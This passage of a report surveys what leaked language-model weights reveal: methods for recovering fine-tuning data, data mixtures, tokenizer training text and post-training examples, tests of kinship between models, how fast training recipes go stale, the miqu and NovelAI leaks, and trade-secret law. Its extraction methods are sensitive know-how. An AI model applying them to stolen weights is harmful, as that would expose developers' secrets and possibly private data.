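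SELECT also worked on Llama 3.2 models, which the researchers fine-tuned to predict web text. For the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity (lower is better) was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the true data. For the 1-billion-weight model, SELECT reached 2.61 and choosing the most predictable texts gave 2.63, so comparing weights added almost nothing.

Someone with only a leaked fine-tuned model could use SELECT if the developer had started from a public base model. Otherwise the leak would have to include the base model, or enough LoRA variants to recover it using Horwitz and colleagues' method. None of these experiments involved a frontier model that had gone through several rounds of post-training on millions of examples.

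### Estimating the shares in a fine-tuning dataset

A developer may care more about the proportions in its data mix than about any single example. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try to recover these proportions from the base and fine-tuned weights. The analyst also needs labelled samples from the source of the fine-tuning data.

WARP makes 15 intermediate models by blending the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions. These stand in for the checkpoints that a developer would normally keep private. At each one, WARP measures how strongly training on each sample would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights. It then averages the results for each category of data, on the theory that samples from categories with a large share of the training set will push hardest.

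The program can then turn each category's average score *s* into a share with a fixed formula:

share of category k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)

The sum runs over all the categories, so the shares add up to 1, and τ controls how far apart the shares are. A second version replaces the formula with a small neural network, which learns the conversion by training on practice models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

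Huang and colleagues tested both versions on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two older models with just over 100 million weights each. They used four text collections, with 40 mixtures of each. The table gives the average error in a category's share, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points.

| Method | Error on BERT | Error on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Adding up membership-inference results | 0.063 | 0.141 |
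| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

WARP did poorly on the collection with ten categories, which the averages don't show. Its best GPT-2 result there had an error of 0.063, barely better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. Membership inference did slightly better, with 0.059. The test categories were also labels within one dataset, such as the number of stars in a review. A commercial mixture may have dozens of sources, and an outsider might not know what they are.

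Using real intermediate checkpoints instead of blended ones did not improve the estimates. With the trained network, the error on BERT was 0.074 for real checkpoints and 0.046 for blended ones. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because real training follows a noisier path. Stealing the whole series of checkpoints would therefore do little to improve these estimates.

Huang and colleagues leave large models for future work and question whether a straight line between two sets of weights can represent several different stages of post-training. Even the BERT results are approximate, closer to the rounded figures in Life Spine's marketing than to the exact dimensions the company kept secret.

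### Getting post-training examples from the model itself

Developers normally introduce a chat model's message markers only during post-training, so the model learns to associate them with its post-training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used this association to make models reproduce some of that data. Their method needs only the post-trained model and its message format, not the base model.

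Researchers gave OLMo 2 the markers that open a user's message and left the message blank. The model then wrote its own question, followed by an answer. The researchers repeated this a million times with the 13-billion-parameter version and compared the results with the 939,000 examples its developer had published.

The comparison used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two texts with nearly the same meaning get a similarity close to 1, and Barbero and colleagues counted anything above 0.95 as memorized. One generated question asked for the size of a loan that had built up 5,400 rupees in interest over three years at 12%. It scored 0.97 against an almost identical training question. A character-by-character comparison gave only 0.43, mainly because the training example also included answer options and working.

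In a sample of 100,000 outputs, the character-by-character method found a negligible amount of memorization. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such methods miss at least nine-tenths of what the model reveals. They plot how closely the million outputs came to each real example instead of giving a single recovery rate, and the coverage was very uneven. Examples were more likely to reappear if the dataset contained many versions of the same problem, or if similar text had appeared earlier in training. An unusual example that a developer wrote specially might therefore be harder to extract.

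In a smaller test, the average similarity between an output and its closest training example was 0.892. One published pair with about that similarity has two different stories about renting a car for $40 a day, so a typical output was not a copy.

The 0.95 threshold is also a judgment the researchers made by reading examples. At that threshold, a question in which Emily was 54 inches tall and grew more than her brother counts as a copy of one in which she was 55 inches tall and grew more than her sister. The model has clearly kept the problem's pattern, which a rival might value as much as the exact numbers. With more generic school problems, it is harder to tell whether a model remembered an example or invented a similar one.

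An outsider with a leaked closed model could not make the comparison, because it requires the real dataset. They would have many plausible examples but no sure way to tell which were genuine.

That may not matter to someone who only wants to train a model. Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 generated examples, filtered them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model. They also repeated the original fine-tuning with the real data:

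| Benchmark | Score with the real data | Score with the extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.738 | 0.785 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| IFE, following precise instructions | 0.662 | 0.503 |
| DROP, reading passages | 0.595 | 0.592 |

Across all eight benchmarks, the average score was 0.509 with the real data and 0.497 with the extracted data. The extracted examples contained about 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the originals. Scores fell most on following instructions, which the researchers attribute to too few examples of that kind. A much stronger model filtered the extracted data, which may have raised the scores, so they may not come from OLMo 2's memory alone.

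Reinforcement-learning data leaked too, which is more surprising because that training rewards good answers and does not directly teach a model to repeat questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-weight model with published training data, reproduced some of its training questions word for word, including a long polynomial division. The probability it assigned to some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during reinforcement learning.

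In another test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 57,000 reinforcement-learning problems, extracted and filtered the same number of problems from it, and trained a new copy on those. The copy performed about as well as the first model on four mathematics benchmarks. The weights of a post-trained model can therefore reveal some of the problems that it learned its skills from.

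A lay summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models* calls this kind of data "a developer's secret recipe". Customers of a closed service normally cannot leave the message blank in this way, because the service adds the markers itself, but anyone with the leaked weights can. The experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, so they do not show how much of this data could be extracted from a frontier model.

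### What the tokenizer reveals

A leak usually includes the tokenizer, and the order of its entries contains information about the text used to build it. Most developers build tokenizers by *byte-pair encoding*. The program cuts sample text into bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, then counts again and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer keeps the merges in order because it must apply them in the same order to new text.

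Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to work out how much of the sample text came from each source. Their method needs the tokenizer and some text from each candidate source, but not the weights of the base model or the finished model.

Each merge rules out some mixtures. Suppose that, in equal amounts of text, a semicolon followed by a line break appears 20 times in code and twice in English, while "t" followed by "h" appears 5 times in code and 30 times in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, the share of code *c* must satisfy

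20c + 2(1 − c) ≥ 5c + 30(1 − c)

so code made up at least 65% of the text. Hayase and colleagues collect such conditions for up to 30,000 merges and find the mixture that violates them least. GPT-4o's tokenizer did merge a semicolon with a line break at the 52nd step, a sign that its text included a lot of code.

In tests on tokenizers with known mixtures, the method's typical error in a share was about 0.02 percentage points for five human languages. It was about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because different kinds of English use many of the same words. Accuracy also depends on having samples that match the tokenizer's training text. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia instead of the web text the tokenizers were trained on raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

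Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Estimated content of its training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code and 3.2% non-English text |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English text |
| Early Claude models | 57.5% code, 38.8% English and 3.7% other languages |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% non-English text |

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may be very different from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that the first Llama model's training data was 4.5% books and 82% web pages. The tokenizer analysis gives 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books because books use more standard vocabulary. If they are right, treating the tokenizer's mixture as the model's would overestimate the share of books about fivefold.

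A tokenizer may not reflect the training data of the model that uses it. Meta took the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 more, so most of the merge list reflects OpenAI's choices. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the additions and found that 48.5% came from non-English text, although Meta had reported that just over 5% of Llama 3's training data was non-English.

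Developers often publish their tokenizers to let customers estimate costs, so for many commercial models a leak would reveal nothing new about the mixture of data used to train the tokenizer. Calculating that mixture from the tokenizer takes a day at most, even in difficult cases. A developer with a published tokenizer would therefore struggle to argue that the mixture is not readily ascertainable. Anthropic kept the Claude 3 tokenizer closed, so a leak of that model could have revealed its tokenizer's mixture.

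### Estimating the main training mixture from generated text

The mixture of data used to train a model leaves traces in the text it generates. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates this mixture by having the model generate text from neutral prompts, then using a classifier to sort that text into categories. An outsider can do this without a second model or access to the weights.

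The classifier makes mistakes, so the method first measures its error rates on text of known origin. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 80% of code but also labels 5% of web text as code. If it then labels 35% of a model's output as code, the true share of code, *c*, satisfies 0.80c + 0.05(1 − c) = 0.35, so *c* is 40%. Luo and colleagues solve the same kind of equation for all categories at once.

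Each estimate's score is its overlap with the true mixture of training data, where 100% is a perfect match. With six broad categories, the overlap was 95.1% for the 7-billion-weight version of the first Llama and 94.3% for the 65-billion-weight version. It was between 62% and 66% for three models whose data had 17 categories, and 30.4% for a code model trained on 87 programming languages.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because web pages dominate most of the mixtures. For OLMo 2, the true web share was 95.5%. The method estimated 85.0% and scored an overlap of 89.2%, but guessing that all the data was web text would have scored 95.5%. On OLMo 3, which the researchers held back as a final test, the overlap was 86.4%. The estimate for web text was close, but the method put books at 3.4% when the true figure was 12.6%, and Wikipedia at 8.3% when it was 0.04%. The method recovers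 these smaller shares poorly, and choosing them may be a large part of a developer's skill.

The analyst also has to know the possible categories in advance. Post-training can distort the estimate by changing what a model tends to write, so a leaked base model would be better to analyze than a finished chat model. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method that combines a model's output with formulas for how each source affects performance. It suggests that such techniques could give a rough profile of closed models.

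### From gpt-oss's weights to GPT-5's training data

In September 2025, an independent researcher used the weights of the open model gpt-oss to find evidence about the training data of GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model. The two models use essentially the same tokenizer, so the researcher could use gpt-oss's embedding table to choose which tokens to test on GPT-5.

The analysis began with the *norm* of each token's row in the table, which is the square root of the sum of the row's squared numbers. About 936 tokens had very low norms, around 2. Most were reserved markers and fragments of characters that probably never appeared in training, so weight decay could have shrunk their rows. The English tokens with the highest norms, above 200, included "accordingly", "code" and "settings". The researcher suggested that these high norms might reflect a late stage of reinforcement learning on programming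 tasks.

Many of the non-English tokens with high norms were odd, including Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. A phrase's presence in the tokenizer shows only that it was common in the text used to build the tokenizer. To find out whether the models had also trained on these phrases, the researcher asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss to translate about 50 of the Chinese ones and name their language.

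This works as a test because a model receives each such phrase as a single number, without its characters. If that number never appeared in training, the model cannot learn what it means. For instance, when the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it output a word in Malayalam, an Indian language. Anthropic's Claude 4, which the researcher used as a control, translated the Chinese phrases correctly every time.

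The researcher asked GPT-5 about each phrase four times. It was right every time for 18 of the 49 phrases in the published results and never right for 19. It recognized the name of a Chinese military website and several phrases from adult sites. These successes are fairly strong evidence that the phrases were in its training data. Such evidence is unusual because membership inference usually fails on models of this size.

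The weights do not show where OpenAI got the strings. The models did better on phrases that appeared more often on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a rank correlation of 0.448, but those phrases may also be common elsewhere. GitHub hosts both spam and lists of phrases for content filters to block, so GPT-5 may have learned some of the phrases from those lists.

The evidence from the norms is much weaker than the evidence from the translations. One reader objected that many factors affect a norm, and that the researcher should have run experiments to separate them. The explanation for the low norms assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to the embedding table and used a separate table for output. The file confirms that gpt-oss has separate tables, but OpenAI has not disclosed its use of weight decay. The researcher also could not explain why rare spam phrases had high norms when weight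 decay should have shrunk those norms.

Someone might in principle work out from the low norms how many training steps OpenAI used, but only if they also knew the learning rate and the decay. The translations do not depend on any of these assumptions, because the researcher used the norms only to choose which of some 200,000 tokens to try, and the evidence about GPT-5 came from its answers.

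## What an older model shows about its successors

One researcher could use gpt-oss to study GPT-5 because the two models share a tokenizer. Two models from one developer may share much more than that, or almost nothing, depending on how the developer made the later one. The developer can train the new model from random weights, continue training the old model's weights, or assemble the new model from parts of the old one.

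| How the developer makes the successor | What the old weights show about the new ones | Whether someone with both files can detect the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Training from new random weights | Nothing, weight by weight | No |
| Training the old weights further | The starting point, but not the change | Yes, even after long further training |
| Pruning, merging or enlarging the old model | Some of the new model's parts, before later training altered them | Yes, often layer by layer |

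### Starting again from random weights

If a developer trains a new model from scratch, its weights will not line up with the old model's, even if the architecture, data and settings stay the same. Each run starts from different random numbers, and every adjustment depends on the current weights and the text that comes next. The work of one hidden unit in the old model may be done by a different unit in the new one, or by several. Hidden units can also be in any order. The 2,880 units of one gpt-oss expert have more than 10^8,700 possible orders, and nothing makes two separate runs settle on the same one, so weights at the same position in the two files are unrelated.

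Zhu and colleagues tested whether using the same recipe makes two models' weights detectably similar. They trained two models with the 7-billion-weight OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Their test for whether models are related gives a *p-value*, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance. The p-value should be close to 0 for related models and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for unrelated ones. At four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens of training, the main test gave 0.64, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.82, so it detected no resemblance between the two sets of weights despite the shared recipe.

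Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, after Meta had shared it with researchers, and Meta released Llama 2 that July. The 7-billion-weight versions have the same architecture and tokenizer, but Meta trained Llama 2 from scratch, and the p-value for the pair was 0.60. Anyone with the leaked file therefore had the design of the small Llama 2 four months early, but no approximation of its weights.

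An old model can still provide indirect evidence about a successor trained this way. Developers tend to reuse data, so if the leaked model has memorized a passage, it is worth testing through the successor's paid service whether the successor has memorized it too. The developer may also have used the old model as a teacher, in which case the successor may share some of its habits even though the two models' weights would look unrelated.

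### Training the old weights further

If the developer continues from the old weights, each new weight is the old one plus a change:

new = old + change

Someone with the leaked file knows only the older model's weights, not the changes that further training made to produce the successor. Horwitz and colleagues could separate base weights from such changes when they had several variants of one base and each change was low-rank. Someone with only the leaked file has no variant of the successor, and ordinary further training can change every weight independently.

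The difference in weights between an older model and its successor may be tiny. In the Mistral-7B variants that Horwitz and colleagues used, supervised fine-tuning had changed a typical weight by 1/200 of the largest error in the 4-bit rounding example. A later round of mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens would probably change the weights much more. But the size of the change is a poor measure of what an outsider lacks, because even a change as small as the one from fine-tuning can turn a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions.

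A rival could still train the old weights further with its own data and methods. The resulting model would differ from the successor but might compete with it.

### Building a successor from parts

When a developer makes a new model by pruning an older one, the older model's file contains some of the weights the new model starts from. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make two smaller models. If the 8B model had leaked before then, an outsider would have had the starting weights for much of both smaller models, but wouldn't have known which layers Meta would keep.

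Merging usually means averaging the weights of two or more related models. In the simplest version,

new = *s* × old + (1 − *s*) × other

where *s* is the share of the old model. The leaked file supplies neither *s* nor the other model. Some merges instead copy whole components. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with an unusual mixed architecture, took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues found the connection by comparing individual tables, and the matches included the embedding table and some of the attention tables.

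Developers can also enlarge a model. The Korean company Upstage made SOLAR 10.7B from two copies of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. It removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, stacked the remaining 48, and trained the result further. The Mistral 7B file held the starting value of every weight in those 48 layers, but a person who had only that file could not have predicted the arrangement.

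### Error rates of kinship tests

Zhu and colleagues' 21 models form 69 related pairs, all of which the test found, and 141 unrelated pairs. The test's false-alarm rate is mathematically guaranteed. An analyst who accepts only p-values below one in a million will wrongly link unrelated models one time in a million, whatever data the developers used. The guarantee holds as long as training applied the same rules to every hidden unit in a layer, as common optimizers do.

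Some of the comparisons with Llama 2-7B show why the test uses weights instead of outputs:

| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | Descended from it? | p-value from the weights | Difference in outputs (logarithm; higher means more different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.62 |
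| Llemma | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | −10.24 |

Code Llama's outputs differ more from its parent model's than the outputs of two unrelated models do. Training on code changed its behaviour a great deal but did not reorder its hidden units.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can easily defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. In Llama-style layers, two separate tables feed each hidden unit, and a shuffle has to reorder both tables in the same way or the model stops working. The program matches the units of the two models using the first table, matches them again using the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. They agree if the models are related, and otherwise only by chance.

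This second version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. The scores for related pairs were again too small for the computer to represent. The researchers also replaced the hidden units of one layer of Vicuna with a newly trained set, and repeated this for each of the 32 layers. The test still linked every altered model to Llama 2. A more determined attempt at disguise might succeed, since nobody can list every change that preserves a model's outputs.

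*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a newer method that also uses only the weights. Training gives even unrelated layered models some structure in common, so the method first removes that structure and then compares what is particular to each model. On small test networks and GPT-2 models, every descendant, including fine-tuned, pruned and quantized ones, scored higher than every unrelated or distilled model. The method also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2-style models into three related and seven unrelated. Seven unrelated models give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, because a test that wrongly linked a third of unrelated models would still get all seven right about 6% of the time.

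All these tests require both sets of weights. The developer has both, as would an expert with access to the developer's files, but an outsider with a leaked model and a paid account for the successor has only the leaked model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that work from a second model's outputs, but they require the first model's training data. They are also expensive, because they require either a great deal of output or the retraining of several models. A developer could use them on a suspected copy, but someone who had stolen only the weights could not use them to find out whether a closed successor descended from the stolen model.

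### Components that developers reuse

Whatever happens to the weights, a developer seldom replaces its whole recipe at once. OpenAI disclosed several things that gpt-oss, released in August 2025, took from earlier models:

| Component of gpt-oss | Where it came from | Whether a leak of the earlier model would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | An extended version of the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini | Yes, but OpenAI had already published it |
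| Alternation between full and short-range attention | GPT-3, from 2020 | Yes, if the settings came with the file, but a paper had described it |
| Filters for hazardous biological and similar material | GPT-4o | No, because they are separate programs |
| Reinforcement-learning methods | Similar to those for o3 | Only through their effects |

The components that a model file exposes most clearly were already public. The file doesn't contain the unpublished filters and reinforcement-learning methods used to make the model. Someone with GPT-4o's weights might have noticed that it gave little information about certain dangerous topics and guessed that OpenAI had filtered them out of the training data. That would not have revealed the filter's rules, and post-training could also have caused the gap by teaching the model not to give out information it had learned.

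A model's behaviour can show that its developer reused training methods. OpenAI says that gpt-oss has a personality similar to the models in ChatGPT because it used similar reinforcement-learning methods to train them. An outsider who had studied a leaked model's manner could perhaps recognise the same methods in a successor, but reconstructing them would be much harder. The evidence here is OpenAI's own explanation, since outsiders had no access to the methods.

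### Settings that transfer from small models to large ones

A leaked prototype may be much smaller than the model that follows it. Its settings could still matter, because developers often choose the settings for a large model by experimenting on small ones. The difficulty is that the best learning rate usually changes with the model's width. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues showed how to adjust the starting weights and learning rates so that the best choice stays nearly the same. For the large internal tables, with an optimizer of the common Adam type, the rule is

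learning rate for the large model = learning rate for the small model × (small width / large width)

If a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the large model at a width of 4,096 should use 0.004 / 16, or 0.00025. Other parts of the model follow different rules. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. Settings that keep a model from fitting its data too closely, such as weight decay, did not transfer reliably.

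Meta said in April 2025 that it had set learning rates and starting weights for Llama 4 with a technique called MetaP, and that the settings carried over to different widths, depths, batch sizes and amounts of training text. Whole methods can also carry over from small models to large ones. Muon, the optimizer used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, became known through a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors.

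An outsider who found a leaked prototype's training settings could therefore make a good guess at some of its successor's settings. But files made for running a model normally omit training settings. The transfer rules also make these settings less valuable to steal, if rivals can find good ones themselves through small-model experiments that need little compute.

Some design choices also work differently at different sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model. With 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as much computing, it was 26 times as efficient. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which splitting a model into experts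 saves 10% in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A developer might leave such a feature out of a small prototype and put it in the full-sized successor, which would mislead anyone who assumed the two had the same design.

### How quickly a recipe loses its value

Even an accurate copy of an old training recipe becomes less useful as better ones replace it. Researchers measure this by tracking how much computing a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability.

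Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then described each model's ability as

ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The constant *k* shows how much a model gains from more compute with an unchanged recipe. The researchers estimated it as 0.168 from three generations of Llama models, each of which came in several sizes. The other term, *b*, represents the quality of the recipe, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. A year's improvement in recipes is therefore worth a factor of

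e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

in compute. At that rate, a rival using a two-year-old recipe would need about 6 × 6 = 36 times as much compute to match a current model.

The true figure could be very different. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because the three Llama generations imply different values of *k*. The first Llama gives 5 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers are suspicious of the higher estimate. Epoch AI's newer essay makes a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. Small differences in the yearly rate matter a great deal after two years:

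| Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra compute for a recipe 4 months old | 1 year old | 2 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Epoch AI's low estimate) | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 1.8 times | 6 times | 36 times |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 50 times (the high estimate in both) | 3.7 times | 50 times | 2,500 times |

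Miqu was about four months old when it leaked, so its recipe was probably still more than half as efficient as the newest recipes. But these estimates describe the industry's leading models, and one company's recipe may improve faster or more slowly. They also assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the comparison of transformers and LSTMs contradicts.

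The old weights do not become outdated in the same way as the recipe, because nobody has to pay for the training again. Their abilities stay the same while other models improve. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a leading model that leaked two years after its release would trail the best models by about as much as GPT-4 trails GPT-5.

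How much a leaked model reveals about its successor also depends on which parts of the recipe are improving. Epoch AI points out that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not that different, even though the models are nearly six years apart, which would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency at 10 times a year. It attributes much of the improvement to better data, including text written by other models, and some to designs that help more as training runs grow. On that view, a leaked model's architecture would remain a fair guide to its successor's for years, while its data mixture would go out of date much sooner. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs and still found very rapid gains.

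### Recent figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Statements from the leading companies also suggest that recipes are changing quickly. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that much of the recent progress in AI had come from better algorithms. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the count includes post-training and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

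If improvement comes mainly from recipes, successive models from the same developer will differ more in the parts that a weight file hides. Training compute is itself one of those parts. A common estimate of it is

compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

and a leaked file supplies only the number of weights. DeepSeek published both numbers for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 49 billion weights and 32 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations for the main training stage. As IT之家 notes, most laboratories keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that disclosure had a competitive cost for Anthropic but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

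Anthropic and OpenAI have also published their base models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first long stage of training but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A model from late 2025 would therefore be a worse guide to one from late 2026 than the year between them suggests.

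Someone with a leaked OpenAI base model could not place it exactly on that curve, because OpenAI measured the loss on a private collection of its own code. The curve shows that the later models improved, but not how OpenAI improved them.

On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the sudden change came about because OpenAI had struggled to scale up its base models for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with more computing power. As evidence, gw cited a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a model from around March 2026. The explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, OpenAI's staff already knew many of the improvements that its models did not yet contain. A model leaked in 2025 would have shown the recipe OpenAI had used, which was well behind what its researchers had learned.

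Developers act as if their current know-how is valuable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal evidence at Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Customers had already been using Claude models for years, so Anthropic evidently thought that competitors could not learn the same things from the models' behaviour. Competitors might have learned more from the weights, which they did not have.

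### What happened after the Mistral and NovelAI leaks

Mistral released a stronger closed model, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024, four weeks after miqu appeared. Mistral reported that the new model scored 81.2% on MMLU. The converted copy of miqu had scored 75.5%, though the two tests may have used different procedures. Mistral did not publish Mistral Large's architecture, data or weights, and no outsider is known to have reconstructed them from miqu.

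In July 2024 Mistral published the weights of the next version, Mistral Large 2, for research use. That makes it possible to compare the leaked model with a later one:

| | Miqu | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 88 |
| Width | 8,192 | 12,288 |
| Hidden units in each layer | 28,672 | 28,672 |
| Sets of keys and values in each layer | 8 | 8 |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,768 |

Miqu and Mistral Large 2 have the same general design, and two of the numbers match exactly. But their widths differ, so almost none of miqu's tables would fit into Mistral Large 2, and Mistral could not have made the later model simply by training miqu further. Someone using miqu in January 2024 to predict the later model would have got the style of architecture right but the size badly wrong. The leak would have helped little even with the correct guesses, because miqu had the same dimensions as Meta's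 Llama 2, which were already public.

In October 2022, NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures, announced that an intruder had entered its code repositories and that proprietary software and source code had leaked. The weights of its image model, launched only days earlier, circulated with the code. NovelAI had made that model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which is public. Hobbyists were soon running the leaked model on their own computers and merging it into others.

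NovelAI kept improving its models after the leak. In November 2023 it launched a third version, built on SDXL, a newer and much larger public model from the developers of Stable Diffusion. The leaked weights could not have been a starting point for this version because its architecture was different. The company later described its fourth version as its own design, no longer based on Stable Diffusion. The leaked code could have stayed useful longer than the weights, because ideas about preparing images and captions can carry over to a new base model.

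Both companies kept selling closed models after a leak, so losing one model need not end a business. Their histories are much weaker evidence about whether the leaks exposed later secrets. A rival that had learned something useful from NovelAI's code would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. NovelAI also published a description of several of its techniques within days of the leak, and in 2024 it released a technical report on the third version, so a competitor that used those methods could have learned them lawfully. Customers may have stayed because the services were convenient, even if secrets had been exposed. Both leaked models were also built on public ones, so they contained less of their developers' own work than a model built entirely in-house would.

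## Whether facts worked out from a leaked copy were lawfully learned

*Reverse engineering* means working backwards from a finished product to find out how its maker built it, and trade-secret law normally allows it. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* says that a trade secret is easier to get than a patent but gives weaker protection, because anyone may reverse-engineer the product or develop the same thing independently.

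Estimating a data mixture from a model's weights is reverse engineering in the ordinary sense. But the rule allowing reverse engineering developed for products that people could buy, whereas an analyst has a leaked model because somebody stole it or broke a promise. No court is known to have decided whether that makes the analysis unlawful, so the answer depends on the statutes and on cases about other products.

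### Improper means in American law

Section 1839(6) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021) defines *improper means* to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. The definition excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition".

The exclusion does not mention where the product came from, so a rival with a leaked model could argue that it had only reverse engineered it. The developer would reply that "any other lawful means" shows that Congress meant only lawful reverse engineering. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most state statutes are based, supports the developer. It requires the engineer to have acquired the product itself by fair and honest means, such as buying it on the open market. Judges often consult the comment, but it does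 not bind them.

Section 1839(5), which GovInfo publishes, sets out who is liable. A person misappropriates a trade secret by doing any of these things:

- Acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means.
- Using or disclosing it without the owner's express or implied consent, after learning it by improper means.
- Using or disclosing it without consent while knowing, or having reason to know, that the knowledge came through someone who had used improper means or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy.

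A separate rule covers secrets that get out by accident or mistake, such as when a developer uploads the wrong file. Someone who uses the secret is liable only if they knew, or should have known, about the mistake before they materially changed their position, such as by building a product around it.

Whether facts worked out from the leaked miqu model were lawfully learned could depend heavily on what counts as "reason to know" and "implied consent". The first people to download miqu may not have known whose model it was, but after Mensch's post nobody following the story could claim ignorance. A user might argue that Mensch's request for attribution implied consent, but Mistral could answer that asking for credit did not give anyone permission to extract its training methods.

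### Lawful possession in European law

The European Union's directive is more specific about which products people may study. Article 3(1)(b), reproduced in *Chapter II Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product if it "has been made available to the public", or if they possess it lawfully and have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it.

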